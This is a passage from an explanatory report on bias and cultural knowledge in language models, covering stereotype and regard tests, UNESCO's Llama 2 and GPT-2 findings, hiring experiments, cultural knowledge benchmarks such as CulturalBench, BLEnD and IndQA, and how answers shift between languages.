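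Still, stereotyped associations have persisted in newer models. Bai and colleagues found them for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight tuned models, including GPT-4, which had shown little bias on standard tests. Apsel and Jones tested 15 of the same stereotypes in later models, with and without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering).

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
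|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Apsel and Jones chose stereotypes that had shown up consistently in Bai and colleagues' work, so a wider selection would probably give lower scores. The first row also compares two different OpenAI models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. Claude's drop is better evidence, because only the reasoning setting changed.

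### Sentences about women and gay people

The regard score comes from Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*. They wanted a more specific measure than sentiment analysis, which measures whether a text's language is positive or negative overall. Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, although it makes XYZ look bad. A sad sentence can also show high regard for XYZ, as in "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone."

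To measure regard, researchers give a model the start of a sentence, such as "The woman worked as", and collect many continuations. A second program, the classifier, then rates each one. In an example from *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the classifier gave a probability of 0.97 for negative regard, 0.01 for neutral, 0.00 for positive and 0.02 for other. The classifier learns from sentences that people have rated. Sheng and colleagues trained theirs on 212 sentences, and it was right about 78% of the time on a test set of only 30. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) warns that the classifier may itself be biased, and that a few sentence openings can't prove a model is free of bias.

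UNESCO reports that about 20% of Llama 2's completions were sexist or misogynistic when the sentence began by mentioning a person's gender, such as "The woman was regarded as the property of her husband." When the sentence was about gay people, about 70% of Llama 2's completions and 60% of GPT-2's were negative. According to TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study shows generative AI likely to propagate negative stereotypes* (2024), one completion described a gay person as "regarded as the lowest in the social hierarchy".

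These examples begin with "was regarded as", and another of UNESCO's examples uses "was thought of as". Both phrases are among the ten openings that Sheng and colleagues devised, and both introduce what other people thought. The sentence about the husband's property could come from a history of marriage law. A regard classifier would probably still rate it as negative, because it rates how the woman appears, not whether the writer approves. The completions do show that prejudice was a likely continuation of such a sentence for Llama 2, but they are weak evidence of what it would write about women or gay people in answer to an ordinary question.

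*Dialect vs Demographics* deals with a similar problem by subtracting the negative score of the Wikipedia text that matches each prompt from the score of the model's text. Some of the Wikipedia texts are negative because they describe grim history, so the subtraction leaves only the negativity that the model added.

The 70% and 60% should also be compared with figures for straight people, because a model might write negative completions about anyone. Sheng and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-2 in 2019 and found more negative regard for gay people than for straight people. GPT-2's completions were also more negative about women than men when the prompt concerned work, but more negative about men when it concerned reputation, as in "was regarded as".

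Later tests of tuned models did not reproduce the result for gay people. Bai and colleagues tested models that included three tuned versions of Llama 2 and found a slight bias in favour of gay people, both in word associations and in decisions about candidates. Other groups have fared worse. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked models directly, but in association tests the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", regardless of language.

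### Old models and the products built on them

GPT-2 is an untuned base model from 2019. UNESCO groups it with Llama 2 as a "foundational" model, so the team probably used the base version of Llama 2 too. The most alarming figures come from these two models. The Star's *International Women's Day* reported at the time that GPT-3.5, the only one of the three that the public was using as a chatbot, was less biased than the others.

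In Tech & Learning's *UN Research Sheds Light On AI Bias*, UNESCO's Leona Verdadero replied that the older models still matter because they are open. Developers around the world, often at small companies in poorer countries, build new products on them and may carry over their faults. UNESCO also sees openness as an advantage because outsiders can examine and correct open models more easily.

This is a good reason to test open models, but a product built on one may not show the same bias. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested two African models that share the same Llama design. They compared each model's direct answers about who does a job or household task with the gender it gave to characters in scripts and other media. The Nigerian model, N-ATLaS, shifted towards men in its scripts. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model,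 shifted slightly towards women, though the shift was of borderline statistical significance. Its developers had trained it further on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. A company's additions to an open model can therefore affect its bias as much as the original model does.

The 2024 figures are also still being cited after newer models have replaced the ones tested. Carmo's June 2026 UN News article, *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, reports a warning from UN Women that about one in five responses were sexist when researchers had language models complete a sentence that began with a person's gender. The test and the figure match UNESCO's result for Llama 2, but Carmo names neither the model nor the year, so a reader could easily take the figure for a measurement of current chatbots. Carmo also cites a study that found gender bias in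 44% of 133 AI systems, but doesn't say how many were language models. UN Women's complaint about policy rests on a separate finding that only 24 of the 138 countries assessed mentioned gender in their national AI strategies.

### Women in stories and job applications

In the texts that Llama 2 generated for UNESCO, women worked in domestic roles four times as often as men. Its stories about boys and men often used words such as "treasure", "woods", "sea" and "adventurous", while those about women often used "garden", "love", "gentle" and "husband". The open models also gave men a wider range of jobs, such as engineer, teacher and doctor, and often cast women as servants, cooks or prostitutes.

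The most recent similar test found smaller differences in the same direction. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories for a daughter or a son, varying the storyteller and the family's country of origin. In the 62,873 English stories, those for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and relationships) than those for daughters. They also had 18.9% more words for high assertiveness and 3.7% fewer family words.

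A parent would struggle to notice this in a single story, because agency words rose only from about 32 to 35 per 1,000, a difference of less than half a word in a 150-word story. But the balance of words tilted towards agency for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the tilt was uncertain for Mistral 7B. These figures are not directly comparable with UNESCO's fourfold gap, which concerned the characters, because the prompts specified only the child who would hear the story.

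Models now often write about more women than men, but still give each gender stereotypical jobs. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found this in ten models, which distributed women across jobs in a way that was closer to human stereotypes than to real employment figures. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3, before and after tuning, for stories about workers whose gender they didn't state. The base model already made most occupations more female than they are in the United States, and tuning multiplied the odds of a female character by 3.14. If a base model wrote about women half the time, that would raise their share to about 76%. Carpenters and mechanics were still overwhelmingly male after tuning.

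Gadhia and colleagues' results also complicate the objection that UNESCO tested untuned models. When they stated the worker's gender, the OLMo 3 base model's output showed slightly higher regard for women than for men, so lack of tuning alone doesn't make a model demean women. However, UNESCO's wording, "was regarded as", calls for an opinion about a person, while a worker's biography doesn't.

Models don't always produce a surplus of women, either. When Kazemi and colleagues asked five general-purpose models directly who does a job or household task, an average of 44% of the answers were male, but 66% of the characters the models wrote were men. For cooks, the male share rose from 16% to 79%. The shift was largest in Hindi and Yoruba, and small in English when the prompt named India, Kenya or Nigeria. Gendered verbs may explain some of the shift in Hindi, but Yoruba pronouns don't mark gender.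 Kazemi and colleagues compared the models with a survey of local people, which leaves open whether a model should match local expectations or treat the sexes equally.

In hiring tests, the bias has mostly reversed in newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applications that differed only in the name, asking whether to arrange a phone interview with each applicant. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points and names common among White Americans by 2.12. Of the 12 models released since 2024 and tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear preference. On race, nine of 13 newer models favoured names common among Black Americans, and four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so the evidence for a reversal over time depends on one early model.

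Other hiring tests also find a preference for women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across the models it tested, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used a Japanese setting, four of five models gave significantly higher scores to candidates with female names.

These results seem to contradict Bai and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 tended to recommend a White candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. But Bai and colleagues asked the model to divide two jobs between two people, whereas Gao and colleagues asked about one applicant at a time. A model could favour Black applicants for interviews and still rely on a stereotype when it has to decide who gets the better job.

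### British and Zulu characters

For its cultural comparison, UNESCO had the models write about British and Zulu men and women. The models gave British men varied jobs, including driver, doctor, bank clerk and teacher. They were more likely to make Zulu men gardeners and security guards, and about 20% of the texts about Zulu women made them domestic servants, cooks or housekeepers.

This contrast can't be generalized to culture as a whole. It compares the people of a rich country with one ethnic group in South Africa, so the two groups differ in nationality, race and wealth. Comparing British with Japanese people, or Zulu with Afrikaner people, might have given a different result. Data on the jobs Zulu women actually hold would also help show whether the stories exaggerate inequality in the labour market or only reflect it.

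In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) remove part of this problem by comparing groups within South Africa. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings with each of 12 names. Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of cities, have little money and come from families that had made sacrifices for them. Those with Afrikaner names had university places and planned careers.

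The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because there are only 96 stories. The most striking contrast also seems to compare stories with different openings. In ChatGPT's story about Mthokozisi Sithole, he straightens his sheets and faces the day, which fits the opening in which a character gets out of bed. Schalk, an Afrikaner, plans to thank his teachers and join an engineering society, which fits the opening in which a character collects a school-leaving certificate. A character who has just received exam results is likely to make plans for the future, whatever their race.

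UNESCO's study provides little evidence about Anglo-American bias in particular. People in many societies link women with the home, so a model could have learned this association from text from almost anywhere. The results even seem to conflict with the surveys, in which models lean towards the values of countries that are more accepting of homosexuality. That conflict may only reflect the difference between a tuned chatbot stating an opinion and an untuned model finishing a sentence. The British and Zulu stories are consistent with the idea that a model has more detailed knowledge of British life. But the prompts specified who the characters were, so the stories can't show which nationality a model would choose by default.

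One of McKenna and Tshuma's stories does show such a default. When the prompt said only that "Sioux McKenna" got out of bed, ChatGPT put her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna tried again, logged in to her own account, the character became a South African researcher who drinks rooibos tea. This is a single example, and nothing in the first prompt suggested South Africa.

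Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, compared far more cultures, asking GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries and naming only the nationality. The stories had national symbols and themes, but the plot was nearly always the same: someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing community events. The problem here is different from the one UNESCO found, because the stories were too similar across countries. This is strong evidence of homogeneity, but to show that the plot is American, the stories would have to be compared with ones that people in those countries write themselves.

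## Tests of what models know about life in different countries

A model that writes much the same small-town story about 236 countries may have little information about them, or it may have a good deal and leave it out. Knowledge tests check the first possibility by counting a model's correct answers to questions about a particular place, such as what people there eat for breakfast or what its driving examiners expect. Deciding which answers are correct is hard because no reference book lists, for example, the usual snacks of Ethiopian preschool children.

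### From a custom to a score

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) based the questions in *CulturalBench* on contributors' own experience. In their example, a contributor notes that Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turns this into the question "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" with four options, including tissues and a book. The contributor then tries the question on a model and can reword it to make it harder.

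Next, five Singaporean nationals who lived mainly in Singapore before they were 18 answer the question. They can tick several options or reply that they don't know. An option counts as correct if at least four of the five tick it. The team discarded questions with no correct option, which left 1,696 of more than 3,000. These are all in English and cover 45 countries and regions.

The test has two versions. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The hard version turns each option into a separate true-or-false question, and the model scores only if it answers all four correctly, so guessing scores 6.25% on average.

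The best of the 29 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the easy version and about 61% on the hard one. People scored 92.4%. Chiu and colleagues suspect that multiple choice lets models guess from associations. A program that chose the option most closely associated with the country's name, without using the question, scored 40.4%.

The hard version exaggerates the gap between models and people. A model that judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right on 61% of the questions (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61). The human score is identical for both versions, which suggests that people saw the four options side by side, while the models judged them one at a time. The human score was also bound to be high because the team had already removed the questions on which local people disagreed.

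On the hard version, models averaged 57.9% for North America, 51.8% for northern Europe and 51.5% for South Asia, but only 41.5% for South America and eastern Europe and 37.8% for the Middle East. A simple bias towards the rich West doesn't explain South Asia's high score. Chiu and colleagues suggest that South Asia scores well because companies hire many Indian workers to write and rate training examples. Models developed in a region didn't always score best on it. GPT-4o beat the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek on East Asia, and the French model Mistral Large on western Europe.

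### The same questions in 16 places

Contributors to CulturalBench wrote different questions for each country, so a low score for the Middle East could mean its questions were harder. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *BLEnD* by asking the same 500 questions about 16 countries and regions. Local people wrote the questions, which covered food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The team removed any that made sense in only one country, inserted each country's name into the rest and had native speakers translate them into 12 languages besides English.

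One question in BLEnD asks for a common snack for preschool children. Five people from each place gave up to three answers each in their own words, and reviewers merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep". A model's short answer is correct if it matches any answer on the resulting list. BLEnD also has a multiple-choice version, in English only, in which the right option is the country's most popular answer and the wrong ones are answers from other countries. The two versions contain 15,000 short-answer and 37,557 multiple-choice questions.

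In a 2024 test, 16 models averaged 79% on short-answer questions about life in the United States asked in English, 69% for Spain in Spanish, 51% for Iran in Persian, 21% for northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic. Even the best model, GPT-4, had best and worst results that differed by 57 percentage points. It scored 32 points lower for North Korea than for South Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean.

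The mistakes differed by country. Reviewers judged that nearly half of the wrong answers they examined about Ethiopia were stereotypes. GPT-4 kept answering food questions about West Java with seblak, a famous local dish. Most of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea described life from a South Korean perspective. For Azerbaijan, it invented a basketball star.

The gap between languages is probably smaller than these scores suggest. A program compares the model's words with the list and can miss a correct answer that has a different word ending, a serious problem in some languages. When a research team later had people check one system's Persian answers, the system's score rose by 18 points. A score of 100% is also unrealistic. On average, only 3.16 of the five local respondents gave the most popular answer to a question, so another person from the same country would also give some answers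 that are not on the list.

### What has changed since 2024

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 17 more combinations of language and place and opened it to research teams as a competition. On the new multiple-choice questions, the gap has largely closed. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 92.7%, and the best team averaged 94.8%. GPT-4.1 did better on Bulgaria and Ecuador (both 99%) than on Australia (90%), possibly because Australian habits resemble British and American ones, which would make some wrong options harder to rule out.

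Short answers are another matter. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5%, with large differences between places and languages.

| Place and local language | GPT-4.1 in the local language | GPT-4.1 in English |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
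| Singapore, Tamil | 65.2% | 85.2% |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% |

Using the local language usually helped when there was plenty of text in it, as in French and Japanese, and hurt when there was little, as in Irish and Basque. Myung and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. Ecuador is an exception, since Spanish is one of the best-documented languages online.

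GPT-4.1 scored 27 points higher for Singapore than for Sri Lanka when both sets of questions were in Tamil, so language does not fully explain the differences in scores. It may have learned more about Singapore, but the Singaporean answer lists may also be easier to match. The model scored at least 65% for Singapore in all four languages tested.

Question format made a large difference in the results for Morocco, because recognising a local custom among foreign ones is much easier than naming it without help. GPT-4.1 picked the Moroccan answer out of four options 85% of the time, but produced an acceptable answer of its own only 43% of the time in English and 31% in Arabic.

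The leading team used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and gave it passages about the relevant region to read before it answered, but its average was also 59.5%. It did better than GPT-4.1 in Irish and Basque, but scored just 32% in Moroccan Arabic, where no team got above 36.4%. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct ones that the matching program rejected, so the score a perfect model would get is unknown.

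Scores on the original BLEnD questions probably overstate progress. The questions have been public since 2024, and some teams reported perfect scores on them for China and nearly perfect scores for Ethiopia in Amharic. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained models such as GPT-5 and Gemini on these questions, so they based their main results on the new sets.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models with 59 questions in Igbo, a major Nigerian language. People rated the free-form answers instead of relying on automatic matching, and marked language and cultural knowledge separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about five times as high on cultural knowledge as the next best model. The poor performers included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages. All eight models are small or fairly old, so the results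 show a wide gap between models in one language, but not the limits of the best models in 2026.

### Exams that local authorities set

Exams come with answer keys, so researchers don't need people to vote on the right answers. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. The exams range from school tests to medical and driving licence tests, and native speakers wrote them for use in their own countries. GPT-4o, the best model tested, correctly answered about 77% of a sample of 22,635 questions.

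That average mixes local knowledge with general school knowledge. About a third of the full collection covers subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the right answer is the same everywhere, and models found some of those questions especially hard. History allows a fairer comparison, because some countries have separate exams in their own history and in world history. GPT-4o did better on world history than on the country's own history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. In Persian, it scored more than 66% on geography and sociology, but only 43% on professional certificates.

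The limit on answer length created part of the gap between languages. When Romanou and colleagues let GPT-4o write up to 512 tokens instead of 50, its average score rose by 3.1 points, but its Uzbek score rose by 17.2 and its Armenian score by 13.1. In the languages that gained most, GPT-4o often explained the context before choosing an option, so the 50-token limit cut off correct answers. Scores at that limit therefore understate what the model knows in those languages.

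### Translating an American exam

Collecting local exams takes a lot of work, so developers have often translated an English test instead. They usually choose Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from anatomy to American history. A high score on the Swahili translation may show only that the model can answer questions about American law in Swahili.

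For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had at least three people check each of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. By majority vote, 792 (28%) required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. In humanities subjects the share was 68%. For example, under their instructions, the questions on moral scenarios must be answered by the moral standards of the United States.

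The paper at one point says that the 28%, or 792 questions, require knowledge of Western cultures. This is an overstatement, because the 792 include questions about every part of the world. Of the questions with a culture label, 86.5% concerned the West, and of those with a region label, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. If these shares hold for all 792, roughly 680 questions, or 24% of the sample, concern the West. The lean is still strongly Anglo-American, since the United States accounted for 73.9% of the questions about Western culture and Britain for another 8%.

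The team then translated MMLU into 41 more languages, using Google Translate and human translators. Reviewers edited 36.9% of the machine translations they checked. But 16 of the languages had only machine translation, so a low score in one of them could be due to a bad translation rather than a weak model.

Singh and colleagues recommend scoring culturally specific questions separately from the rest. The ranking of 14 models shifted more on the culturally specific questions, with an average of 5.7 changes in rank per language compared with 3.4 on the others. Models also scored higher on the culturally specific questions, apparently because these come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, while the rest include more medicine and science. In a smaller set with equal numbers of both kinds, models did worse on the culturally specific ones.

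The leading models no longer differ much on translated tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes the company's translation of MMLU into 14 languages as saturated, meaning the top models all score close to the maximum. These scores show progress in using other languages, but they are little evidence of what models know about the countries where people speak them.

### Questions written locally and chosen to be hard

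IndQA is OpenAI's attempt at a replacement, starting with India. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. OpenAI had 261 Indian experts, including a Telugu screenwriter and a professor who specialises in temple architecture, write the questions directly in these languages. The experts also listed what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. A model then checks each answer against the list, and the score is the share of points earned.

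The news site Parameter reported that GPT-5 scored below 40% when the test came out in November 2025. OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed, using GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and partly GPT-5 itself to select them. The score therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-5 knows Indian culture as a whole, because the questions were chosen to target known weaknesses. This selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors' models, which weren't used to choose the questions. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between languages, because each language has different questions.

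A test from July 2026 gives a more recent picture. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, had native speakers write 1,064 short-answer questions in 11 languages from local sources, on subjects such as history, customs and idioms. The team tested 21 models and scored each with a formula that penalises wrong answers but also a model's failure to answer:

F = 2 × C × A / (C + A)

C is the share of all questions answered correctly, and A is the share correct among those the model tried to answer. The table shows the two best models and one from ByteDance, the Chinese company where several of the researchers work.

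| Model | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.9 | 79.7 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 | 51.8 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 53.3 | 48.0 | 55.7 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 33.4 |

Comparing one model's scores across languages is risky because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the Thai questions are easier and the Japanese ones harder. Gemini's result therefore does not mean that it knows Thailand better than Japan. It is safer to compare different models in the same language. GPT-5.5 beats Doubao in every language except Chinese, where Doubao leads by 11 points. This suggests that developers can give a model a local advantage, although Chiu and colleagues found no such advantage in the Chinese models they tested in English two years earlier.

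A cautious model can appear to know less than it does on this test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, far below the older Claude Opus 4.6. But it gave no definite answer to 38.8% of all questions, and when it did answer, it was right more often than any other model except Gemini. It correctly answered 39.5% of all questions (C) and 64.5% of those it attempted (A), which gives an F of 49.0. Someone asking about funeral customs may find an admission of uncertainty more useful than a guess.

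Most models were overconfident. When they reported more than 90% confidence, they were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and a small version of Doubao by only four to five points and did not improve DeepSeek-V3.2's, probably because much of the material is hard to find. The team checked the 913 questions in languages other than English and found direct English-language evidence for the answers to only 43.

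These scores also call for some caution. While the questions were being written, the team flagged those that three existing models answered too easily, and reviewers could replace them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top model, also marked the answers. It only had to check whether each answer contained the correct fact, which leaves less room for favouritism than marking an essay would.

### Japanese stereotypes that translated tests miss

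Translated tests can miss a model's biases as well as gaps in its knowledge. For *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), six Japanese annotators wrote short conversations, each with two possible replies from an assistant, one of which relies on a stereotype. In one conversation, a Japanese student asks how to greet a white exchange student. The biased reply suggests a greeting in English, assuming that a white person speaks it, while the other suggests one in Japanese. Five other Japanese people chose the unbiased reply 91% of the time.

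On Shiotani and colleagues' test of stereotypes specific to Japan, nine models chose the unbiased answer 23% of the time on average, and none exceeded 33%. The same models typically scored between 50% and just over 80% on three Japanese tests of social bias adapted from English ones. Shiotani and colleagues conclude that the adapted tests don't capture stereotypes specific to Japan. They call all nine models "Japanese LLMs", but three are versions of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose Chinese model.

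The low score calls for the same caution as the IndQA score, because the annotators tested every scenario on GPT-4o and kept only those where it chose the biased reply, rewriting scenarios up to three times. This is how the other models could score far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The result does not mean that they would rely on stereotypes in 77% of ordinary Japanese conversations.

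The filter also weakens the comparison with the adapted tests, because they differ from JUBAKU in how items were selected as well as in origin. Applying the same filter to translated scenarios would show how much each factor contributes. Small rewrites of scenarios that GPT-4o had first answered without bias were enough to lower other models' scores too. But scenarios in seven of the ten categories needed less than one rewrite on average, so the annotators often got a biased answer from GPT-4o with their first draft. They had found real weaknesses, although the 23% is a poor measure of how common those weaknesses are.

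### What a correct answer leaves out

Critics object that all these tests reduce culture to trivia. A model can know that a packet of tissues left on a seat in Singapore reserves it, and still advise a tourist to move the packet and sit down. Chatbots' handling of the Indonesian word *malu* in Gareth Barkin's test is a real example. Chen and colleagues accept the point and describe factual knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for cultural understanding. The tests are therefore more useful when a model fails than when it passes, because a model can hardly take into account a custom it doesn't know, but may still ignore one it does.

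An answer key for a whole country also leaves out people who live differently. BLEnD's multiple-choice version accepts only the most popular answer, and its five respondents sometimes came from the same area. CulturalBench dropped questions on which local people disagreed, which are often those where regions or minorities differ. The team tried to fix this for Britain and the United States. For example, when most British respondents could not answer a question about a Welsh custom, the team asked people in Wales. They could not do the same for most other countries because the recruitment platform did not sort people there into smaller groups. The test therefore represents minorities best in the two countries that critics consider overrepresented.

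It helps when tests accept several answers, but models score much lower on such questions. CulturalBench has 142 questions with more than one correct option, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, where both chopsticks and spoons may be right. Models averaged 20.9% on these and 49.6% on questions with one correct option. The difference for people was only 6.1 points. Even when a model gives the typical answer, it often rejects other common ones.

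Finally, the questions in these tests reveal which culture they are about. BLEnD names the country, and a question in Thai about Thai customs gives a strong hint. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises BLEnD's design and argues that researchers should test models without this "linguistic crutch". That would test a model's defaults, and a model can fail such a test despite knowing the facts, as GPT-4o did with Veselovsky and colleagues' question about pumpkins.

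## The same question in another language or dialect

A question in Thai gives a model a hint about who is asking. To isolate the effect of that hint, researchers ask the same model the same question in several languages and compare the answers. If a model had a single Anglo-American standpoint, its answers should agree in every language. ChatGPT's accounts of Buddhism nearly did when Luo, Puett and Smith tested it in 2023. Most later studies have found differences, but estimates of their size vary, and it is often unclear whose views the answers in another language reflect.

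### What has to stay the same

Two answers can differ for reasons other than language, such as chance. A journalist at The Argument therefore asked three chatbots each question three times in every language, and found that answers could vary substantially within a single language.

Translation can also affect the results. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write short political texts in 16 languages, using prompts built from 1,770 translated phrases, and scored how far each text leaned for or against a policy. Replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the score by 0.163. Changing the language moved it by 0.284, and changing the model by 0.085. A single word choice in a translation could therefore shift the score more than half as much as a typical change of language.

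Even when a question is translated perfectly, the answers may differ for good reason. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that a text about public transport may reasonably mention different institutions in Portuguese than in Chinese. The difficult cases are those where the language changes a judgement and the user can't tell.

### Psychological tests in Chinese and English

The best-known study of this kind is *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, which Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. They tested ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and a preview version of GPT-4. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that each model took each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, starting fresh every time.

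The first group of tests measured social orientation, which is independent if a person puts their own goals first and interdependent if they put the group first. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" (quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*). They also chose between pairs of circles that overlapped more or less, to show how close a person is to family or colleagues. In Chinese, both models gave more interdependent ratings and picked circles with more overlap.

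The second group measured cognitive style. An analytic thinker explains behaviour by personality and relies on formal logic, while a holistic thinker pays more attention to the situation. One puzzle gave the premises that everything made of plants is healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants. The models were more likely to accept that "cigarettes are healthy" follows logically when asked in English, and more likely to reject the conclusion as absurd when asked in Chinese. In Chinese, they also rated it more likely that two fighting kindergarten children would one day become lovers, which the researchers took as a sign of holistic thinking, which expects things to change.

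The language also affected which insurance slogan GPT recommended. It tended to choose "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese. When the researchers told the models in English to answer as a Chinese person, the answers moved close to those they had given in Chinese.

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards were made for people. A common measure of effect size, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers:

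d = (average in Chinese − average in English) / standard deviation

When a model answers the same question 100 times, its answers often vary less than those of 100 people would. Suppose its answers average 4.0 on a seven-point scale in English and 4.2 in Chinese, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each language. Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, is then 1, which counts as large even though the averages differ by only 0.2 points. A large d therefore shows that a shift is consistent, but readers have to judge its size from the difference in scale points.

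Repeating questions also doesn't make up for having few of them. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, counted 4 to 12 items per task in the original study. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four similar tasks and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. None of the four tasks showed an overall effect of language, and Sun and Wang conclude that the original result came from the particular models and questions used.

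They call the effect of language "minimal", which slightly understates it. The difference between languages was significant in 7 of the 32 combinations of model and task, when chance alone would produce one or two. But the affected models changed from task to task. For example, Qwen and DeepSeek showed a difference on the first task, and Kimi and GPT on the last, so no model had a consistent Chinese or English outlook.

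The new tests also differed from the originals. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote their own. They also required the model to justify every answer, which can change the answer. In the task about explaining behaviour, they told the models in both languages to respond as an average Chinese person. The original study had found that such an instruction largely removes the difference between languages, so this task was unlikely to show one. The original finding may still hold for the two models it covered, but there is little reason to extend it to chatbots in general.

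### Political issues from American and Chinese news

Language makes a clearer difference when the subject is international politics. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, took 30 issues concerning China from American news and 30 concerning the United States from Chinese news. They framed each issue in three ways and inserted it into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel, in both English and Chinese. Two American and two Chinese models each received the resulting 36,000 prompts.

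Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable towards the issue. The table shows the percentage of texts on the favourable side minus the percentage on the unfavourable side, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
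| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

Neutral texts were the largest group throughout. In English, all four models, including the two from China, wrote more unfavourable than favourable texts on the China issues, and DeepSeek was about as critical as GPT-4o-mini. All four were more favourable on these issues in Chinese.

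Lim and Röttger write that models favour China and disfavour the United States when prompted in Chinese, but their figures support the claim about the United States only for the Chinese models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama became more favourable on both the Chinese and the American issues when they wrote in Chinese. Part of the change in these two models may be a more positive tone in Chinese on any subject.

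A favourable text about an issue is not always favourable to the country. The "US issues" include China's report on human rights in the United States and closer ties between China and Russia against the United States, so praise for either would hardly be pro-American. The China issues include censorship and cyber-espionage, which invite criticism of any country. The totals therefore can't show how favourable a model is to either country, but they do allow a comparison between languages, because the issues stay the same.

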